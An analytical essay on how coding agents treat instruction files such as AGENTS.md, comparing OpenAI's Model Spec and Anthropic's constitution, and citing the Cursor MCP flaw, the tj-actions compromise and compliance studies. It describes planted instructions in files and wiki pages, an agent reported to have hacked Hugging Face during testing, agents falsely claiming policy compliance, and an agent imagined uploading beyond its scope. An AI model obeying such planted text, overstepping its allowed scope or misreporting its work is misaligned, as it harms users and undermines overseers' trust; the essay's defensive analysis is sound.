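The April 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required a higher-level instruction to delegate authority "explicitly". The October version dropped that word from the procedure and accepted that users sometimes delegate by implication. In OpenAI's example, when a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, the assistant should act in line with the project's AGENTS or README files and relevant code comments.

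OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as a clarification that relevant tool outputs may have "implicit authority" if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. It looks more like a change, because an AGENTS.md that the user hadn't mentioned would have been only information under the April wording, whereas an ordinary feature request is enough to give it authority under the October wording. Perhaps OpenAI called it a clarification because people already expected coding assistants to behave this way.

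Unlike the hirer in *British Crane Hire*, the user in OpenAI's example doesn't have to know anything about the usual terms. Read literally, the example would apply equally to a newcomer to the project and to its maintainer.

The rest of the passage partly corrects this by saying that the assistant should consider how much the user probably knows about the text and controls it. OpenAI adds that an AGENTS.md in the folder where the agent is working is probably more trustworthy than a "stuff.txt" in a downloads folder, and that the assistant shouldn't trust a random web page at all. But a file's location is only a rough guide. A stranger's project also has its AGENTS.md in the expected place, and the user may have written stuff.txt. The user's knowledge and control are a better test, and would make the agent more careful with the stranger's file.

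Under the October text, an assistant that finds instructions in a tool output should ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user might have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the assistant should ask the user. In any other case, it should make its best guess and tell the user prominently what it assumed.

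Applied to RELEASE.md, these responses mostly match the conclusions drawn from the court decisions. The agent would ignore a paragraph about the monthly newsletter, use the new test command, and ask about the upload or the paid build service. The fourth response fits small uncertainties that a court would rarely see. If the guide now lists changes by date but earlier releases grouped them by subject, the agent can follow the new order and mention it at the end.

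### The Model Spec's fixed reference to itself

OpenAI has a clear rule about versions for one document, the Model Spec itself. The April 2025 text told the assistant to follow the version it was trained on and ignore "any previous, later, or alternative versions" unless a top-level instruction, which only OpenAI could give, explicitly said otherwise. Apart from that exception, this is a fixed reference.

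At that time OpenAI's system messages belonged to the top level, so OpenAI could in principle have used one to move a model to another version. According to its release notes, OpenAI renamed the top level "Root" in September 2025 and placed it above system messages. The October text repeats the rule about versions in a root-level section but omits the exception. Root instructions come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains. OpenAI apparently now has to train a model on a new version before that version applies to it.

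A fixed reference makes sense here because anyone can paste a document headed "Model Spec, latest edition" into a conversation or leave one on a web page. If a model followed the newest version it came across, a stranger could rewrite the rules meant to protect it from strangers. The American rule on privately written safety standards (1 CFR 51.1) similarly fixes the edition, unlike the AAA's arbitration rules.

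However, the public can't easily tell which version a particular model follows. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in December 2025, August 2026 and October 2026, so someone who reads the latest text may be using a model trained on an earlier version. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 text, so even the right version is an imperfect guide.

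OpenAI's reason for keeping its own rules fixed doesn't apply to RELEASE.md. The Model Spec limits the effect of every other text, so it makes sense to prevent changes to it during a conversation. A release guide is useful because colleagues can correct it, and if the agent had to ignore all later versions, it would keep following the guide's mistakes.

### The 2026 revision and Anthropic's reliance on judgment

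On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

The effect on delegation seems modest. The release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* mentions new guidance on context, memory and human oversight, but no change to delegation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an update to the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its system of ranked instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". He also noticed a new warning that the model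 must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work or acting indirectly.

Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, likewise starts from the position that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, because their authors are not its principals. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email containing instructions. Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but it should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on what its principals want.

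If the user shares the email and writes "please do what she asks", the user's sentence is the instruction and the email supplies the details. This is effectively delegated authority, though the constitution doesn't use that term and has no procedure for collecting candidate instructions and removing them one at a time. Anthropic generally prefers to develop Claude's judgment rather than write a rule for each situation, and it keeps absolute prohibitions for a small number of extreme cases. It usually wants Claude to trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but the order isn't strict.

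Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI is moving towards this approach. CNA says the five values echo Anthropic's method. thezvi thinks the gap may have widened, because the Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Both can be accurate, since OpenAI has adopted the language of values but kept the ranks.

The difference matters less for instruction files than it first appears. Ranks are most useful when instructions from different levels conflict, as with the developer who banned outside uploads. Usually, a user has named a file and the only doubt is how much of it the user meant to adopt. Every reading is a user-level instruction, so OpenAI also has to rely on "context, common sense, and careful judgment."

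### Adopting and identifying a file

In *Northrop Grumman*, Chief Judge Michel looked for wording that adopted a document instead of merely acknowledging it. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec puts less weight on wording. The assistant has to consider several clues to an instruction's meaning, including its context, background knowledge and the user's history. The Model Spec gives no examples of phrases such as "see RELEASE.md" or "RELEASE.md may help", so models could reasonably differ on whether a doubtful phrase adopts the file.

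Anthropic's constitution has Claude decide the same question based on its understanding of what the principal wants. On this point, both companies' rules are closer to agency law than to the objective test in *Shaw*.

A court that can't tell which document a contract refers to, as in *Affinity*, has to decide whether the terms bind anyone. OpenAI's Model Spec gives an agent more choices. Under its guidance on unclear requests, an assistant should offer a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When taking actions, it should also try to limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. An agent that finds two release guides could run the tests from the more likely one and ask which guide is right before publishing anything.

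This is better than a single standard of clarity. The user loses a few minutes if the agent runs the wrong tests but may lose much more if it publishes to the wrong place, so the agent should need more certainty before publishing than before running tests.

### Versions and later changes

Neither company states which version of a delegated file applies. The October 2025 Model Spec comes closest. Its list of situations that call for special care includes a user who delegates authority to a web page that an adversary has corrupted "since the last time the user checked it". That example measures change from the user's last check, whereas *Shaw* used the date of the agreement and the AAA uses the date of the claim.

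The time the user last read the file is a good starting point because it shows which text they knew about. But an agent can seldom find out when that was, so it shouldn't assume that someone who wrote "follow RELEASE.md" on Monday knew what the file said that day.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of an employee who asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a page of the company's internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, which now mixes ordinary policy with steps that would weaken the team's login protection and give outsiders control of its accounts. The assistant should describe the suspicious steps and ask for confirmation before changing anything. OpenAI clearly doesn't think that an explicit instruction to follow a page covers everything the page may later contain.

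The wiki example is rather easy, because almost any security team would object to those steps. thezvi finds the answers to many examples in the 2026 version so obvious that they teach little about hard cases. The assistant in the wiki example catches the tampering because the steps look wrong. A more careful intruder would leave the login rules alone and replace one address with a plausible alternative, which wouldn't look wrong.

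The 2026 version has a harder example. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must stop because of a problem with the bank details, presumably that they have changed. A $3,000 invoice would be within the limit, and paying it would be the same kind of action as before, but the money might go to someone else. The same reasoning would apply to an edit to RELEASE.md that changed only the server's address.

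The Model Spec also lets users change their minds, since a later message prevails over an earlier one at the same level. In an example from the 2026 version, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. According to Clubic, the model asks once whether the user wants to make an exception and places the order if they confirm. thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly.

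His view is somewhat persuasive for instruction files. A user might write "never upload without asking me, whatever I say later" because they expect to be tired and careless on the night of a release. If the later request comes from the same person, a short confirmation is probably enough. The confirmation would be useless if the file could supply it, so the agent should accept an exception only from the user.

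### Purpose

The Model Spec deals well with text supplied for a limited purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer runs a customer service assistant that has no authority to offer free shipping. The developer gives the assistant a customer's written preferences, to use only for style. These preferences include ending every reply with thanks for shopping at the store and granting any shipping discount the customer requests. The customer then asks for free shipping.

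The right reply refuses the free shipping and thanks the customer for shopping there. OpenAI counts a reply as wrong if it grants free shipping or leaves out the thanks. *Guerini* limited the government's specifications to their purpose in much the same way. Counting the missing thanks as an error is a useful addition because it makes ignoring the whole document a mistake too.

The developer in this example made the assistant's job easy by stating the purpose and separately ruling out free shipping. Most users who write "follow RELEASE.md" do neither. In those cases, the October 2025 text offers only the instruction to ignore what is "clearly unrelated" to the task, but the difficult lines in a release guide are usually related to releases in some way. The line about attaching customers' bug reports to the release notes would pass this test, so any objection to it has to be based on the rules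 about harm and surprise.

### Surprise and the limits of a task

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to minimise "bad surprises", which it defines as unexpected, lasting harm from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. This resembles the rule in *Interfoto* but depends more on consequences. An odd formatting rule wouldn't matter much because it is easy to reverse, but a fairly common step such as deleting old packages could justify asking the user first.

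Examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and giving someone wider access to a system. The assistant should prefer actions it can undo and take precautions before those it can't, such as making a backup or doing a trial run.

The October 2025 text also requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for a task, which limits the goals the assistant may pursue and the costs it may run up, and sets the points at which it must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and, before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Clubic reports the same figures from the 2026 version.

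The assistant must keep to these limits unless the original user or developer approves a change, even if going beyond them would help the user. So an adopted file can't widen its own authority, unlike the AAA's rules in *Blanton*. If the user has allowed $50 for a release and RELEASE.md requires a build service that costs $200, the file can't raise the limit. The user doesn't have to foresee every bad instruction an editor might write, because the spending limit blocks the purchase whatever reason is written in the file.

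The limits have to be specific enough to show whether a particular action is allowed. A scope that allowed the agent to "publish the release" wouldn't settle whether it could use the second server. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since people who are constantly asked for approval stop reading the requests.

In October 2026, Infobae reports, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, which lets users explicitly relax it. thezvi regrets the move, but mentions that when he consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the move made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

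The move could matter for delegated files, because nothing in RELEASE.md could weaken the rule while it was at root level. Now an editor could add "this project accepts all side effects" and argue that the line has the user's authority because the user said to follow the file. The agent should reject that argument under the strict standard of *First Options*. A user who wants to give up a safeguard should have to say so in their own words. It would help if OpenAI made this explicit.

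Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to weigh harms of this kind as part of its general judgment. That may work better for a harm nobody has listed, such as release notes that reveal a customer's illness, but it gives the user less to rely on beforehand than a fixed budget does.

### Testing models on adopted and planted instructions

A published rule describes how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. For instruction files, any such test has to measure two opposite mistakes. A model may carry out an instruction that an outsider planted in a text, or it may refuse to follow a file that the user adopted.

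A single score can hide either mistake. Suppose 95 of a test's 100 instructions are steps the user wants and five are planted. A model that obeys everything makes the right choice 95% of the time but follows all five planted instructions. If it instead ignores all files, it resists those five but is useless for the job. The study by Gloaguen and colleagues that Kearns describes is evidence only about agents' willingness to follow files, not about whether they would have refused a harmful instruction.

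A good test would also put the same instruction in a file the user told the agent to follow, in a file merely present in the project, and on a web page the agent opened while looking for something else. If the agent behaved the same way in all three cases, the user's delegation evidently made no difference. Some of the planted instructions should be plausible, such as a changed server address, because if they are all alarming, a model can pass by recognising the language without considering who wrote it.

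Some trials should contain no planted instruction, because models can exceed their limits while pursuing a legitimate goal, and a test that only measured whether models obey outsiders would miss this. CNA links the scrutiny of OpenAI before its 2026 revision to an incident in which an autonomous agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The agent preparing a release might find that the project's server is full and decide to upload the package somewhere else, even though nothing in RELEASE.md suggests doing so.

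## Approving a file by its name or by its contents: coding agents and software builds

The Model Spec lets a user delegate authority to a file without specifying which version the user meant. A coding tool has to specify this, because it must store a record of what the user approved when they click "approve". The form of that record determines whether the approval still counts after somebody edits the file.

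A tool can record an approval by storing the file's name. If the user approves RELEASE.md on Monday and a colleague adds an upload step on Tuesday, the tool follows the changed file on Wednesday because its name is still on the list. The tool can instead store a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that becomes completely different if even one byte changes, such as a comma. On Wednesday the new hash doesn't match the stored one, so the tool treats the file as unapproved. Programmers use the term "pinning" for tying an approval to a file's exact contents.

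Approving a file by name works like a moving reference, and pinning it works like a fixed one, though the second match is less close. Shaw kept his 50% after the University of California changed its policy because the old text still governed his inventions. A build system that downloads a pinned version of some code also keeps using the old version. But a tool that has stored only a hash can't restore the approved text from it, so after an edit it has no approved file to use until the user decides what to do.

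### Cursor's approved tool configurations

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent. The agent can use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. A configuration file, often shared by everyone working on a project, contains the commands that start these tools. Cursor required the user's approval before using a configuration, but versions up to 1.2.4 did not require it again if the configuration changed.

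According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, someone who could edit an approved file could replace a harmless command with a malicious one, and the user would get no warning. Cursor received a report of it on July 16, 2025. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports that version 1.3, released later that month, fixed the flaw by requiring the user's approval every time someone modifies an entry in the file.

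The users had agreed to the first configuration, but on Justice Phelan's reasoning in *Badie* that agreement would cover only the kinds of change they could have expected. Few users can have thought that approving one harmless configuration also permitted any command that a colleague, or somebody with a colleague's password, might put there later. In the new version, approval has the same effect as pinning, and an extra click seems a minor inconvenience when the file contains commands that run on the user's own computer.

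### The version labels in the tj-actions incident

Many software projects on GitHub use "actions", ready-made components that run automatically when someone changes the code. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, detects which files a pull request changes. A project can choose a version of an action by its tag, a label such as "v35", or by the hash of a commit, a saved state of the code.

In March 2025, attackers used a maintainer's login details to move the tags to altered code, according to TAG Security's *tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromise*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected on March 14 and 15. The altered code exposed passwords and access keys in the logs of automated builds.

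CIRCL's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025) puts the number of affected repositories at over 23,000. That appears to be the number of repositories that used the action, so it probably includes some that had pinned a safe version or ran no builds on those days. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), told affected organisations to find every project that had used any version between the start of March 12 and midday on March 15.

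Projects that had pinned an earlier commit kept the code they had chosen. TAG Security says the altered code spread silently because many users relied on tags, and their builds fetched whatever the tags pointed to.

Once the maintainers had repaired the tags, pinning could instead keep a project on the malicious code. According to the advice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, users of tags didn't need to change their references, because the tags now led to safe code. Anyone who had pinned the malicious commit had to replace it by hand, because a pin keeps pointing to the commit the user approved, even if approving it was a mistake. A careful project could have ended up in that position by looking up the latest version on March 14 and pinning it.

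The incident also shows that a reference can look fixed when it isn't. "Version 35" looks like the edition number of a safety standard cited in a federal regulation. A publisher can't alter printed copies that people already own, but whoever controls a tag can move it, and every project that uses the tag will get whatever it now points to. A user who writes "follow version 3 of RELEASE.md" has a fixed reference only if nobody can change what "version 3" points to, so a hash or a saved copy is safer.

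### What coding agents check when a file changes

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pins its hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that a user must review the exact definition of a hook before it can run. Codex records the user's trust against the hook's current hash. If the hook changes, Codex skips it until the user reviews it again, and prints a warning at startup.

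The pin can miss changes to what a hook does, because the hook's definition often just points Codex to a script in a separate file. OpenAI describes the user as trusting the definition, so an edit to the script would apparently leave the approval in place. Pinning RELEASE.md would likewise miss a change to the script that "make build" runs. To catch these changes, a tool would also have to hash the scripts and any files they call.

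Codex treats hooks installed by a company's administrators as trusted by policy, and employees can't turn them off from the menu for managing hooks. These hooks have authority because of the administrators' position, just as everyone in a company must follow the release manager's version because of the release manager's position.

Claude Code mostly treats instruction files as moving references. It reads the project's main CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, so an edit applies by the next session without anyone approving it. Files in subfolders load when the agent first works there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also rereads the main file after it compacts a long conversation, which means replacing the earlier part with a summary to save space. An edit made during a long job could therefore take effect before the job is finished, even though it is usually best to keep the version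 from the start.

A CLAUDE.md can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps away. The first time an import in a project leads outside the folder where the user is working, Claude Code lists the files and asks the user to allow them. If the user refuses, the imports stay disabled and Claude Code doesn't ask again. Anthropic says this protects against files that other people add to a shared project. But it doesn't mention a new request if one of the listed files changes later, so this looks like approval by name.

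The approval request protects the user from an unexpected file but not from unexpected contents in an approved one. It also depends on where the file is, which is weak evidence of who can edit it. An imported file in the user's own home folder triggers the request, while a colleague's new line in the shared CLAUDE.md doesn't.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, asks users whether they trust a project as a whole. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that once a user trusts a project, its MCP configurations can start without a separate request. It advises people to open unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode and check anything that can run commands before trusting them. This check helps at first, but a later update to the project can add something the user has never checked.

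OpenAI and Cursor ask users again about commands that have changed, while Claude Code reads changed instructions without asking. This distinction makes some sense, because a hook runs regardless of what the model decides, whereas a model may not simply follow a strange line in CLAUDE.md. But the difference shrinks when the agent can run commands itself, since "Upload the package to this server" has the same result in a script as in a paragraph that the agent obeys.

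### How often people edit instruction files

Pinning takes more work when instruction files change often. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files in 1,925 repositories. Between 59% and 67%, depending on the coding agent, had more than one commit. The median gap between edits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex files and about three days for GitHub Copilot files. Edits tended to come in bursts, so these gaps don't mean that a typical file changes that often all year.

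In a random sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded or corrected existing ones, while deletions were less common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which developers said they changed such rules mainly to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Many edits are therefore likely to make the agent more careful, and if a tool ignored them until someone clicked "approve", the agent would keep repeating the old error.

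Only 8% of the sampled commits were pure upkeep, such as reformatting. The rest changed an instruction, so a tool that skipped only formatting changes would still have to ask the user to approve nearly every commit. But many of the instruction changes were tiny. One replaced the command "pnpm setup" with "pnpm run setup", which would hardly worry a user who had approved the first version.

Removing a line can matter more than adding one. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes how the maintainers of rsyslog, a program that handles system logs, told agents to stop running a script that checked code style. That change was probably harmless. If a similar edit removed "run the security tests" from RELEASE.md, the agent would take no new actions, but the release would be less safe.

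### Whether agents follow the text that users approve

Agents don't always follow approved instructions. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used automatically written scripts to check whether agents' commits complied with instructions from real projects. Of the 2,053 instructions they could test, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some but not all.

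These figures are rough. The typical instruction had only three relevant commits, and one of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking scripts and found that only 67 correctly tested what they were supposed to. The split between "always" and "never" remained when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five commits. They could not test instructions that leave no trace in the files, such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for common errors), and much of a release guide consists of such steps.

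Small changes in wording can also matter. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks. It required the agent to put a marker comment inside every Python function it added or changed. They wrote the rule in four ways and measured how often two models, both running in Claude Code, complied throughout a session:

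| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order ("Add the comment …") | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Condition ("If you add or modify …") | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify … without …") | 70.7% | 17.3% |

A lawyer would say that the direct order and the prohibition impose the same duty, and a busy reviewer would probably approve a change from one to the other as a stylistic edit. But Sonnet 5's compliance was 54 percentage points lower with the prohibition than with the direct order. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each kind and one rather trivial rule, so their result doesn't show that prohibitions always work badly. It does suggest that changing "ask before every upload" to "never upload without asking" might weaken a safeguard without changing its meaning.

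Longer documents seem to be harder for agents to follow. Plannotator (2026), a project that makes tools for working with coding agents, describes a benchmark called HANDBOOK.md, in which agents had to obey company policies of 20 to 124 pages while doing office tasks. Missing a single requirement counted as failure, and the best of 30 configurations passed 36.2% of trials. Some agents reported that they had followed the policy when the record of their actions showed that they had not. The policies were much longer than a normal AGENTS.md, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how well agents would follow RELEASE.md, but an agent's own statement that it kept to the approved version is weak evidence.

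Pinning a file doesn't pin the rest of the system either. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that kept the model the same across 35 releases of the software around it. The amount of text the model processed per task rose by over 70%, with no significant gain in tasks solved. Evidently, an update to the coding tool can change how an agent works even when its instructions stay the same.

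Anthropic accordingly describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for blocking an action whatever the model decides. Kearns similarly thinks AGENTS.md should not replace access controls or automatic checks. But OpenAI describes the Codex hook that runs before a tool as only a guardrail, because Codex can often do equivalent work another way. Withholding a server's password from the agent is safer than relying on a hook.

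### A named person's approval

Some projects rely on human review before a change reaches anyone else. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* suggests rules that its open-source projects could copy into their own instruction files. Under these rules, an agent may write to a branch or a drafts folder but may not publish anything or approve its own work. A named person has to merge or post the agent's work. The page is still under discussion and is not yet official guidance.

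The draft mainly covers what agents produce, including code, documentation and release notes. It presumably also covers an agent's proposed change to AGENTS.md. The rule is particularly useful there because an agent that could approve edits to its own instructions would be an editor giving itself a principal's authority.

The reason for the rule is partly legal. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who publishes text to inform the public to disclose if an AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and a named person takes editorial responsibility. The Apache Software Foundation warns that a project that merges agents' work without reading it has "the wording but not the substance" of this protection.

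Under contract law, a party can be bound by terms it hasn't read, as Be Caring was by Blu-Sky's ordinary terms, because the other party needs to be able to rely on a signature. But a reviewer's approval of RELEASE.md is supposed to catch a bad edit before the agent acts on it, and if the reviewer doesn't read the edit, the approval only establishes who is to blame.

A good review also depends on asking the right questions. *Editing Agent Instructions*, from the open-source project verl-omni, has a checklist for anyone who changes the project's AGENTS.md or a guide linked from it. The editor should look for conflicts with other guides and confirm that an agent follows the new instruction. The second check is valuable given Tsuchida's results. But none of the seven questions covers whether the edit lets the agent do something it couldn't do before.

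### The cost of asking about every edit

Suppose a company has 20 instruction files and people edit each one twice a month. The company's agents would request approval 40 times a month under pinning and never under a moving reference. If three of the 40 edits added a new kind of action, such as an upload or a purchase, and the agents asked only about those, they would make three requests.

At three minutes each, 40 requests take two hours a month and three requests take nine minutes. A company can spare two hours, but the total depends on how many people have to answer. If ten developers each approve the files on their own computers, pinning results in 400 requests and 20 hours of work. If one maintainer approves each version for everybody, there are only 40 requests again. If the company also prepares just one release a month, an agent can show both changes to a file together, which leaves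 20 requests.

The time approvals take is probably a smaller problem than the habit they create. People who approve 37 routine edits every month get used to approving, and the three important requests look much like the others. Pinning a file also cancels its approval after edits that can't affect the agent. Claude Code, for example, removes certain comments meant for human readers before it passes CLAUDE.md to the model, so correcting a spelling mistake in one of them would change the file's hash but not what the model reads.

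The moving reference saves everyone two hours, but all three important edits take effect without anyone being asked to approve them. That may be acceptable for a file that only the user can edit, or for one that deals with indentation and naming, but it is a bad tradeoff for a file that determines where an agent sends a company's software.

### Who classifies the edits, and what happens when they are wrong

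Asking about three edits instead of 40 works only if somebody can pick out the right three, which is hard. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had two people independently label the 100 sampled commits. The two disagreed on 34, and a third person had to decide. Some of the six categories relied on fine distinctions, such as whether an edit added a line or a section, so a simpler question might produce more agreement. But people could also disagree about whether an edit adds a new kind of action, just as the courts disagreed about whether arbitration was a new subject or a change to an old one.

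The person who made the edit knows what it is for, and most colleagues would label it honestly. But the label doesn't protect against an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account, which is roughly what happened to tj-actions. Even an honest editor may not realise that a change is important. For example, someone who removes "ask before uploading" to shorten RELEASE.md may think that everybody already knows to ask.

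The agent itself can compare every edit with the earlier text and judge its likely effect, which makes it the cheapest classifier and often a good one. But it has to read an edit to classify it, and the edit can include a sentence such as "this is a routine update that needs no approval". The agent should give that sentence no weight, because the new text has no authority until someone has accepted it, but the studies of compliance suggest that a company shouldn't depend on an agent to do this every time.

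Nothing written in the file can persuade a simple program. The program could flag every edit that adds a new web address, a new command or a price, and every edit that deletes a line containing "ask" or "approve". This would catch both a changed server address and a new upload. It would also flag many harmless edits, and it would miss a new step described in ordinary words, such as "send a copy to our partners as well".

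The program and the agent work better together than either does alone, provided that neither can dismiss an edit the other has flagged. A maintainer can then review the flagged edits. The user is the right person to ask about steps that depend on the particular release, because a maintainer who approves an upload in general may not know that this week's package contains a customer's secret code.

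Both methods allow mistakes, so they should be compared by the mistakes each allows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the classifier catches 90% of the edits that matter and wrongly flags 10% of the other 37. It then sends six or seven requests a month and misses an important edit about once every three months. Pinning flags every important edit, but if the person answering its 40 requests reads only half of them, one or two important edits a month go through unread. Assuming people read all of the classifier's few requests, pinning is safer only if they read more than 90% of its 40.

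A missed edit can also do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm takes three minutes and mildly annoys the user, whereas a missed edit might irreversibly send the package to a stranger. The classifier should therefore prompt the user in uncertain cases, and a company may reasonably pin the few files that control uploads, payments or passwords while letting the rest change freely.

When a bad edit gets through, the company needs to know which jobs used it. After the tj-actions incident, organisations had to search several days of builds to find those that had run the altered code. An agent can make such a search much easier by recording the hash of every instruction file at the start of each job and keeping a copy of the text. This takes almost no time and requires no approval, so it is worth doing even when the user has agreed to follow whatever the file contains.
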